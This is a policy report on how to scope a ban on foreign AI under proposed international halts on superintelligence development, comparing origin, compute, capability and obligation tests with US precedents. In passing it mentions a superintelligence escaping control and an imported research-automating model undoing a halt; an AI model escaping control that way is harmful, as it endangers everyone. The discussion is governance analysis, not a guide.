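# How to scope a ban on foreign AI by country of origin, training compute, capability or verified obligations

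## What a ban on outside AI is for and what its scope must decide

A ban on foreign AI is a law that forbids people and firms in a country or group of countries from buying, selling or using AI made elsewhere. Two recent proposals for an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at every intellectual task) would have participating countries impose such a ban on AI from countries that stay out. Both refer to "AI services" from outside but don't specify the ban's scope any further. A lawyer drafting the statute would have to decide whether it covers a spellchecker or a medical scanner containing a foreign neural network, and whether a foreign company can do anything to become exempt.

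In this report, a halt agreement is an international agreement whose member states stop developing AI beyond a set limit and let others verify that they have stopped. Countries that have not joined are non-member states. The limit is usually set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Drafters favour training compute because a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor.

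A finished model can reach users as a hosted service or as open weights, and the difference matters a good deal for a ban. A hosted service runs on the provider's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so a member state can order the provider, or the networks and payment firms in between, to cut it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. People also make new models from old ones by further training, merging or compression, and the maker of a derivative model may live in a different country from the maker of its parent. The phrase "AI services" fits hosted models well, but the drafter has to decide whether a downloaded file is a service at all.

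### The two proposals

The more detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty with commentary. Member states would ban training runs above a compute limit and inspect smaller runs that exceed a lower limit. They would gather their AI chips into declared facilities and prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They would keep using the AI they already have.

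The draft's provisions on trade with non-members mostly cover exports. Under Article VI, members can expect approval to sell AI chips to each other, but sales to non-members face a presumption of denial, meaning they are refused unless someone makes the case for approval. In their notes, Scher and colleagues consider also barring non-members from renting chips or querying models inside the coalition. Article XII lists "trade restrictions" among the steps to try before sabotage or military force, but doesn't specify which goods they would cover. The import ban itself appears in a companion post, where MIRI describes "import bans on AI services developed in non-party countries" as one straightforward way to make staying outside costly.

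The other proposal, which Eva B presented on the forum LessWrong, is an agreement among middle powers to press other countries into a verified halt without waiting for Washington or Beijing to take part. Members would put comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software, restrict imports of AI services from non-members, and impose penalties that rise towards full economic isolation as a non-member's research becomes more dangerous. The agreement would take effect once its signatories account for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. For verification, Eva B points to articles such as those in MIRI's draft.

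Scholars of international relations have no settled definition of a middle power. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), they tend to classify countries by material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a country describes itself. For a halt, the relevant middle powers are the countries that cannot seriously compete in a race to superintelligence and cannot individually persuade a superpower to stop.

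### The same words under two memberships

"AI from non-member states" describes almost opposite sets of products in the two proposals. MIRI's draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, which its *Summary* says lead the rest of the world in AI by a substantial margin, and other countries would join later. An import ban by that coalition would fall on minor producers. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the two countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would reach their level in a couple of years. On that estimate, the banned AI would at first be worse than what members already have, so members would lose little by doing without it, and the ban would do little for safety until outsiders caught up.

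On the day the middle-power coalition comes into force, the states outside it could hold up to four-fifths of world output. They would include both of the countries that make the leading models, unless one of them had joined. The members would be barring nearly all the best AI in the world from their own markets, with no comparable product to replace it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications, and advises them to build bargaining power and keep a choice of suppliers without severing valuable partnerships. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that middle powers combine weaker models of their own with several overlapping deals to import the best foreign ones. A ban on those imports would require governments to give up the access that both papers advise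 them to secure.

These writers disagree mainly about the future and only secondarily about trade. If superintelligence in anyone's hands would probably end in extinction or in one state's permanent dominance, then a few years' access to better models matters little to a middle power, while the leverage from a common ban may be very valuable. A government that doubts this will see the ban as a certain loss now for a speculative gain. The entry threshold is meant to reduce this problem by binding no member until the coalition is large enough to matter, but the United States could still pressure members one at a time and offer each a reason to leave. The breadth of the ban therefore affects whether the coalition survives, which is hardly a concern for one led by the two superpowers.

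A ban based on membership cannot use export-control lists of hostile countries, because a friendly democracy that has not joined is as much outside as an enemy. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) distinguishes the halt from ordinary non-proliferation because the halt is meant to block dangerous development by anyone, including superpowers and international corporations, and not only to keep a technology from terrorists or rogue states.

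### Pressure, protection and safety

The proposals give three different reasons for keeping outside AI out, and they do not call for the same ban.

One purpose of a ban is to pressure other governments into joining the coalition. MIRI prefers to turn non-members into members, using both inducements (use of the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries) and economic costs. Because governments decide whether to join, a ban with this purpose should cover any AI that a holdout's companies export, dangerous or not, and should end when the government ratifies. This requires a broad test of national origin, because if the ban covered only the most powerful models, most of the holdout's software industry would have no reason to lobby its government.

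An import ban puts no pressure on a country that exports no AI. A secret state programme to build superintelligence, the most direct threat to a halt, has no need to sell anything abroad, so other countries would have to deny it chips instead. The middle-power plan also acknowledges that even complete economic isolation may not move superpowers once they think superintelligence is within reach.

A second reason is to protect member firms. MIRI argues that firms inside the coalition bear compliance costs that less careful firms outside do not, so the outsiders can undercut them, and that firms in countries still deciding whether to join foresee this and lobby their governments against joining. MIRI gives no figures for these costs, and inspection may well handicap member firms less than having to stop improving their general-purpose models. After some years, a foreign rival could have a better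 product at the same price.

A foreign rival's advantage comes from duties it does not bear, and its nationality is only a rough sign of that. A company in a non-member state that has accepted the same limits and inspectors has no unfair advantage left, so a ban meant to level competition ought to admit its products. Such a ban should apply to developers that are not under verified halt obligations, meaning binding limits on training and research, with an outside body checking compliance. It should arguably also exempt small models trained from scratch. Under MIRI's draft, developers inside the coalition may carry out small training runs without approval or monitoring, so a foreign firm that does the same escapes no burden that its local competitors bear. This reasoning does not cover a small model compressed from an enormous one, because its quality comes from a training run that no member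 firm could lawfully have carried out.

Another purpose of a ban is safety. MIRI observes that a non-member state may produce a model more capable than anything available inside the coalition, which makes inference more dangerous. A ban can stop people inside the coalition from running a model that the coalition's rules never planned for. It cannot protect them from the catastrophe that the halt exists to prevent, because a superintelligence that escapes control in a non-member state threatens everyone, whether or not member states had licensed it for sale. Scher and colleagues built their framework around preventing dangerous training, and they concede that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They say it is far easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Their concerns include AI research, because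 a model able to automate much of it could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the limits on hardware. A member state that imported such a model would therefore gain the means to undo its own halt.

The relevant criterion for this purpose is what the model can do, or some measurable proxy for it. The model's country of origin is irrelevant, and the developer's conduct is largely irrelevant too.

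Two hypothetical products show how a ban's purpose changes what it should cover. Suppose a small firm in a non-member state, under no inspection, sells a modest translation app built on its own small model. A drafter who wants to pressure countries into joining the agreement would ban the app, but one concerned with fair competition or safety would have no reason to. Now suppose a country joins, and one of its companies already owns a model far stronger than any other in the coalition. A rule meant to create pressure would admit the model immediately, as the reward for joining. A fair-competition rule would also admit it, because the company now has the same duties as everyone else, even if it keeps its head start. A safety rule should still exclude it, because joining doesn't make the model less dangerous.

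### What the test attaches to

A scope test is the fact that decides whether an AI product falls under the ban. Country of origin, training compute, capability and verified obligations are facts about different things, and a draft that switches between them will be hard to apply.

A ban may depend on whether the country a product comes from is a member. The American debate of 2026 over Chinese models is largely about bans of this type. An official can check membership in a minute, although it is not always clear-cut. Scher and colleagues would encourage Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, to adhere to the halt without signing it, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A rule based only on signatures would exclude Taiwan.

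A test on the developer depends on what the company has bound itself to do. The company can choose to change its result whatever its government does, but only if inspectors have access to its data centres and records, which are in a country that has not agreed to admit them.

The two main tests on the model are a compute line, which covers models trained with more than a given amount of compute, and a capability line, which covers models that reach a given level on specified tests. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by capability, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. That reason carries less weight for imports, because an imported model already exists and someone can in principle test it, whereas the compute was used earlier, in another country, under the seller's control. Drafters should at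 least take this difference into account before copying the treaty's domestic limit into an import ban.

Finally, the scope of a ban can depend on how the AI is used. The body that runs MIRI's agreement could authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, among other things. Use is a good basis for exemptions but a poor one for prohibitions, because a general-purpose model has no single use that an official could check at the point of import. A product with one fixed function, such as the software in a scanner, often does.

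MIRI's draft already contains most of these ways of setting a ban's scope, but none of them was written for imports. Its rule on chip exports depends on the buyer's country, its limits on training depend on compute, and its exceptions depend on use. This report uses three criteria to compare how they would work for imports.

A ban is enforceable if an official in a member state can establish the fact that decides whether it applies, using evidence available there, even when the seller has every reason to hide it. Enforceability also depends on the product's form, because a rule that works against a hosted service may be nearly useless against a file already on a million laptops.

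Harm to ordinary software is the amount of harmless technology that the ban removes from use. This harm is easy to underestimate because legal definitions of AI are usually broad. MIRI's definition covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues, who adapted it from an American bill to protect AI whistleblowers, admit that it is possibly too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. A broad definition does little harm in a whistleblower bill, where it protects a few more people, but in an import ban it removes products from use. Yet they have a reason not to narrow it too far, because a treaty confined to machine learning might push researchers towards another route to superintelligence. If the definition has to stay broad, the ban's scope test must exclude the harmless software.

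A ban's scope affects the incentives of outside developers. A developer has a reason to accept inspection if that would let it into the market, but not if it is barred whatever it does. A barred developer would perhaps have a reason to lobby its government to join, but it may find it cheaper to move its headquarters or sell the model under someone else's name.

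## Barring all AI from non-member states

The broadest ban covers every AI product that comes from a country outside the halt agreement. Membership is easy to check, but the drafter still has to define "comes from", because an AI company can have its shareholders, registered office and data centres in three different countries.

### What makes an AI product foreign

Most definitions depend on a fact about the developer. The place of incorporation is the country under whose law the company exists. Ownership means who holds the shares, and a statute usually sets a percentage above which foreign shareholders make the company foreign. Control is the power to direct the company's decisions, which a person or government can have with few or no shares, through board seats, contracts or pressure. Legal jurisdiction is a state's power to give the company binding orders. A statute can instead use the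 place where the training took place.

These tests give different results for the same company. Suppose Canada has joined a halt agreement and the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia have not. An Emirati fund owns 60% of a Canadian-registered developer, which trains its models in a Malaysian data centre.

| Test | Is the model foreign in Canada? | Evidence a Canadian official would need |
|---|---|---|
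| Incorporation | No | The company register |
| Ownership | Yes, at any threshold up to 60% | Share records, traced through holding companies |
| Control | Probably | Board papers, contracts, signs of who gives the instructions |
| Legal jurisdiction | Yes, if any link to a non-member state counts | The company's staff, assets and legal duties in each country |
| Place of training | Yes | Data-centre records in Malaysia |

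Place of incorporation is the easiest fact to check but the least useful, since a developer anywhere can cheaply register a company in a member state. Place of training and ownership can lead to different results. If Malaysia joined the coalition, a developer training there but owned in a non-member state would be open to inspection and bound by the same training limits as everyone else in the coalition. A place-of-training test would then admit its models, while an ownership test would still bar them.

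Place of training fits the purpose of a halt best, but it is hard to prove because a model's parameters carry no reliable record of the computers that produced them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the Chinese developer Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. Kratsios also said that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. If Kimi K3 was trained in both China and Thailand, an official would have to find out how much of the training happened in each country before deciding whether the model is Chinese or Thai.

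### How American drafters have defined it

American lawmakers and officials have written several origin tests since 2024. They wrote them to address espionage and dependence on rivals, not to enforce a halt, but these texts are the closest models for a drafter.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, is the broadest. It would prohibit imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and exports of American AI to China. The import clause has no size threshold and no list of companies or products. Because it depends on the place of development, it would cover a translation app written in Shenzhen and a model trained at an American company's laboratory in Beijing, but arguably not a model a Chinese company trained in Thailand. Congress has not passed the bill.

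The House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) is a narrower and more carefully defined bill. It applies only to federal agencies and, as PYMNTS reported, to AI from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A "foreign adversary entity" is a company with its domicile, headquarters or main place of business in such a country, or one organised under its laws. The term also covers any company at least 20% owned, directly or indirectly, by persons of that kind together, and anyone under the direction or control of any of these. If the Emirates were on the list of adversaries, the Canadian developer would meet the 20% ownership test three times over.

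A council of federal procurement officials would draw up a list of the banned AI, and the White House budget office would publish it within 180 days. The council would then update it at least every 180 days. With a public list, each agency would not have to trace shareholders itself, and sellers would know whether their products were banned. The owner of a listed product could have it removed by certifying, with evidence, that no foreign adversary had produced it, but not by making promises about its future conduct.

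A halt statute should avoid a flaw in the bill as introduced. Read literally, the bill's list would include only AI that governments had made themselves. The list is to contain AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", and the bill defines a foreign adversary as a country. The ownership and control test belongs to a separate term, "foreign adversary entity", which the listing clause doesn't use.

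Other drafters have named companies instead. According to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA's public database of AI laws, Congress has enacted a provision that defines "covered" AI as the work of DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and High Flyer's associates. The provision applies mainly to government. Naming a company leaves little doubt about who is covered, but a new developer stays outside the ban until somebody adds it.

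The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) against the antivirus maker Kaspersky shows how much work it can take to establish one company's country of origin. The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and supply-chain rules. Kaspersky's US seller was a Massachusetts corporation, so it was American if judged by incorporation alone, but its British parent had its headquarters in Moscow. A Swiss subsidiary sold licences online, and Swiss servers processed data from North American users. A Russian company held the intellectual property, and the founder, who was also majority owner and chief executive, lived in Russia.

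The Bureau relied on jurisdiction instead. Russian law obliges companies under Russian jurisdiction to help the security services, and Kaspersky did not dispute that the obligation applied to it. The company offered to change its American operations and staffing, but the Bureau rejected the offer because employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems. The Bureau also considered the quality of the software irrelevant, since the risk came from how Russia could use it.

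The Kaspersky ban was broad. It covered cybersecurity and antivirus products that the company had designed, developed, manufactured or supplied "in whole or in part", and the integration of its software into other companies' products (Holland & Knight, 2024). People who kept using the software faced no penalty, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*. Banning this one company's products took nearly three years from the Justice Department's referral in August 2021.

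The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule for cars, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), defines its ban by product category and supplier jurisdiction. It covers automated driving software, and the hardware and software that let a car communicate with the outside world, when the supplier is "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" China or Russia. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell cars containing such systems without authorisation, even if every part comes from elsewhere (Mayer Brown, 2025).

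The Bureau started with six vehicle systems, including battery management, and cut them to two after companies and other respondents urged it to narrow the rule. It also shifted the initial burden of proof to companies, which must regularly declare that they have not used prohibited parts. The process took less than eleven months from the first public notice to the final rule. The software ban begins with model year 2027 cars, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues the Final Connected Vehicles Rule* (2025), so manufacturers had time to change suppliers.

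These texts deal with a handful of hostile states, so a drafter could not turn any of them into a halt statute by changing the country names. In a coalition of only the United States and China, an American company would count as foreign in the United States if European, Gulf and Japanese shareholders together held a fifth of its stock. A halt statute would need either a much higher ownership threshold or a rule that counts only shareholders with a real say in decisions.

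Jurisdiction also needs rethinking as a criterion. The Bureau chose it because a government that can give a company orders can force that company to spy. For a halt, the relevant power is being able to open the company's data centres and records to inspectors. The state that can do that is usually the one where the chips are, even if the company is headquartered elsewhere.

The phrase "in whole or in part" causes the most trouble for AI, because developers often build on each other's models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Singapore's national model now builds on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. If Singapore joined a halt and China did not, the phrase would bar Singapore's national model from the coalition. Without the phrase, a reseller could briefly retrain a barred model and sell the result as a domestic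 product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a model can pass into other products under a new name without disclosure of its origin, and is far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The statute would therefore have to specify how much of a derivative's training must be new before it counts as a new model.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Anthropic could not establish its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials had lifted the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

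The order restricted exports, to keep an American product away from foreigners, including those living in the United States. An import ban would sort suppliers instead of customers, which is easier because there are far fewer developers than users and most developers have a registered address. But cloud providers and app stores would face the same difficulty, because they carry thousands of products that contain AI models. A store that faced penalties and could not establish a product's origin would probably do what Anthropic did and remove everything doubtful.

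The episode also shows that restrictions based on nationality can divide a company's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories at up to 70%, and conclude that the order locked most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. That conclusion is overstated, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens. Still, a drafter should make sure that "developed by" refers to the company and not to the nationality of its researchers.

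Allied governments took the order badly. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that it branded allies as adversaries and strengthened their wish for AI of their own. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called it "another wake-up call". An import ban alone would not have quite that effect, because non-members would lose a market but could still use members' AI. A coalition that also stopped serving outsiders, as the middle-power plan's export controls on software might require, would give friendly non-members the same reason to build their own models, which a halt is meant to prevent.

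### The 2026 debate over Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* lists four measures against Chinese AI that American officials considered in 2025 and had dropped by the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four.

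In April 2026 two House committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, and Representative Bill Huizenga proposed sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper queries, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

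The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July. It was cheap and good enough at programming to compete with the American models that companies were paying for. Talk of a ban revived within days. A source told Axios that an Entity List designation would effectively bar Americans from accessing a lab's models without a licence. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the list, but the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, which casts some doubt on that claim.

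Opponents of restrictions mainly cited competition. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that excellent open-source models should be used. Just Security noted that a 27 July industry letter defended open-weight models without mentioning China. Leaving China out is a sensible tactic for companies that want to keep using Chinese models, but it does not answer people who object to the models' origin.

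Supporters of restrictions mostly appealed to experience with Chinese hardware. The House committees recalled that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, years after a first warning in 2012. They argued that AI would be harder to remove than a radio on a mast. This is a good argument for acting before companies depend on a product, but it applies less well to models people have already downloaded. The Just Security contributor, who favours restrictions, thinks a rushed ban would fail for this reason and would look arbitrary to allies without published evidence. The contributor recommends testing the models before restricting them, and using the Kaspersky ban and the car rule as legal patterns.

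The administration settled on a distinction based on conduct. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation and condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that crossed the line. This approach penalizes developers for what they have done, so a Chinese company that trained its model honestly would not be penalized.

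In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but it did not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones, and that the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had still not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

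There was more activity in November, though little of it concerned imports. A new export control restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Two days later, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. These companies would include Airbnb, which runs its customer-service agent on Qwen. The story, carried in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes the plan as a way to discourage Chinese AI without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

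On 20 November the two House committees published their findings and twelve recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the proposed prohibitions, which would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which any origin test would need. So going into December the United States had procurement limits, export controls and a disclosure proposal, but no general ban on private use of Chinese models, and even the committees most alarmed by these models had proposed banning only particular uses.

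### The case for the broad scope, and the case against

Supporters of a membership test can argue that it is faster than the alternatives. Kaspersky spent almost three years replying to subpoenas, contesting the evidence and proposing remedies, while AI developers release new models every few months. Under a membership test, a developer can dispute only where its product comes from. Evidence that a model is safe, or better than local ones, is irrelevant, so companies cannot weaken the ban by winning exemptions one model at a time. The ban ends when the developer's government joins, which is the aim of a ban meant as pressure.

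A treaty obligation would also leave less room for diplomatic concerns to influence the decision. The officials who approved the DeepSeek listing lost to colleagues worried about relations with Beijing, and member states would face a similar worry whenever they had to choose which of a powerful non-member's companies to bar. If the ban follows automatically from non-membership, no minister has to make that choice, though a government under enough pressure could still fail to enforce the ban.

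The pressure the ban would create depends on what the outsider sells. Open-weight models are free to download, so barring them costs the developer little immediate revenue. That may be changing, because Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models, and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months, to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Beijing has also considered export controls on its own models, according to FDD, and a government thinking of restricting exports of its best AI will not be much moved by a threat to bar it.

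The burden on harmless products is easier to foresee. The car rule exempts most foreign technology because it applies only to a narrow product category, which the Bureau narrowed further when it saw how much six systems would cover. A ban on all AI from non-member states has no such limit. With a definition of AI as broad as the one in MIRI's draft, it would cover spam filters and photo software from most of the world, and officials would spend their time on products that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

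A test based only on membership also keeps out a careful developer until its government joins. This is tolerable if the developer can persuade the government to ratify. The developer probably can't do so if it is the only AI company in a small country and has no influence over foreign policy, or if it is based in a superpower that has decided to stay out.

Although the United States has the world's best closed models, it has not barred Chinese ones, partly because American companies like their low prices. Middle powers have no comparable models of their own, so they would find a ban on all outside AI hard to pass and even harder to keep, unless it covered only certain products or gave outside developers a way to qualify.

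## Barring only models above a training-compute line

A narrower ban would cover only models from non-member states whose training took more than a fixed amount of compute. Foreign spam filters and photo software would stay on sale, because training them takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a leading language model. Halt agreements already limit members' own training by compute, so the drafter could start from that limit. But a member state would be applying it to training that someone else ran in another country, perhaps a year or more before the model reached its market.

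### Estimating the compute behind a model

For language models the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the correction. The estimate became standard after a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues.

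Many recent models consist of parts called experts and use only a few of them for any one token. For these models N counts the active parameters, meaning the ones that take part in processing a given token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

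A statute has to specify that training compute is calculated from active parameters, because counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters gives about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, eighteen times the active-parameter figure of about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which is consistent with the lower figure because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason at length.

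The formula can also greatly underestimate training compute. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, yet only 5.1 billion of its parameters are active. To reach that total through ordinary training, OpenAI would have needed more than 160 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Much of the compute presumably went into later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever worked. An official who saw 5.1 billion active parameters and assumed 15 trillion tokens would calculate less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of the published estimate.

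### The lines in use and what they are for

Under MIRI's draft treaty, member states would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and setting them too high could be disastrous. They note that many models close to the frontier in late 2025, including R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were only slightly above the upper threshold.

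Inside the coalition, chip controls help enforce the upper line. The draft bans keeping more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A member state can therefore be fairly confident that nobody within its borders will cross that line undetected, but it has no such assurance about anyone abroad.

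The EU's AI Act sets its line ten times higher, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, limit its risks, keep track of serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted around 20 models above that line at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10²⁶.

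American rules have set the line at 10²⁶ training operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above it. California's law on frontier AI uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, according to the National Law Review, and requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release one. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

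In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a test that combines compute with company size. It would cover developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Line (FLOP) | Rule | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft treaty | The run needs approval and monitoring | Proposed |
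| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | The run is illegal | Proposed |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer must test the model and manage its risks | In force |
| 10²⁵, plus revenue or spending | Anthropic's framework | The developer takes on safety obligations | Proposed |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023 | The developer must report to the government | Revoked |
| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law | The developer must publish a transparency report | In force |

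Apart from MIRI's 10²⁴, crossing these lines gives a developer extra duties but does not make the model illegal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) likewise recommends using compute to identify models that may be risky and evaluations to decide what to do about them. If the EU's line covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary testing. The same mistake in an import ban would shut the developer out of a market and deprive customers of a product, so a ban needs either a more accurate measure or a way to correct errors.

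The only American trade rule with a compute line, the AI Diffusion Framework, dealt with exports. It was published in January 2025, abandoned by the next administration, and used a line of 10²⁶ training operations to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A government controlling exports can demand training records from its own companies, but one controlling imports usually can't demand them from the developer.

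A ban meant to protect member firms would naturally use the compute limit those firms must obey, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft. The draft also has a lower threshold, so a local developer training at 10²³ needs approval and monitoring, while a foreign competitor at the same scale has had neither. Lowering the import limit to 10²² would remove the competitor's advantage, but it would also cover many modest products, since a model with a billion active parameters reaches 10²² after training on fewer than two trillion tokens.

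The drafter also needs to set a cut-off date. MIRI's limit applies only to new training. If a coalition without China copied that limit into an import ban but left out the date, the ban would bar DeepSeek-V3 while members kept using their own older models trained with as much compute or more. A date is fairly easy to apply to open-weight models, because public repositories and archived copies show when a file first appeared. It is harder to apply to a hosted service, because the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

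### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, through better algorithms and better data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They used 1,324 results on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

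where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each built by one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year.

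At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and less than 10²⁴ after about 15 months. A model trained with just enough compute to cross the EU's line would soon have an equally capable successor below MIRI's.

The estimate is very uncertain, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly gain, which would lengthen the 15 months to 20, while the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold gain, which would shorten them to 9. The full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold one. When the researchers tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to a ninefold yearly gain. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to check.

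The most relevant rate for an import ban is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an already demonstrated ability falls, and this may be faster. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives a much higher figure, suggesting that the compute needed might fall sixtyfold each year. A commenter objected that the result depended heavily on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes it easy to find equivalents that need less. The objection weakens the case for sixtyfold as a general rate, but a drafter worried about imports should still expect the compute needed for some abilities to fall that quickly.

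A second problem with a fixed line is that spending on training is also growing. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's line by the end of 2028, up from about 20 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of AI models, concludes that regulators using a fixed line will have to cope with many models or raise the line over time.

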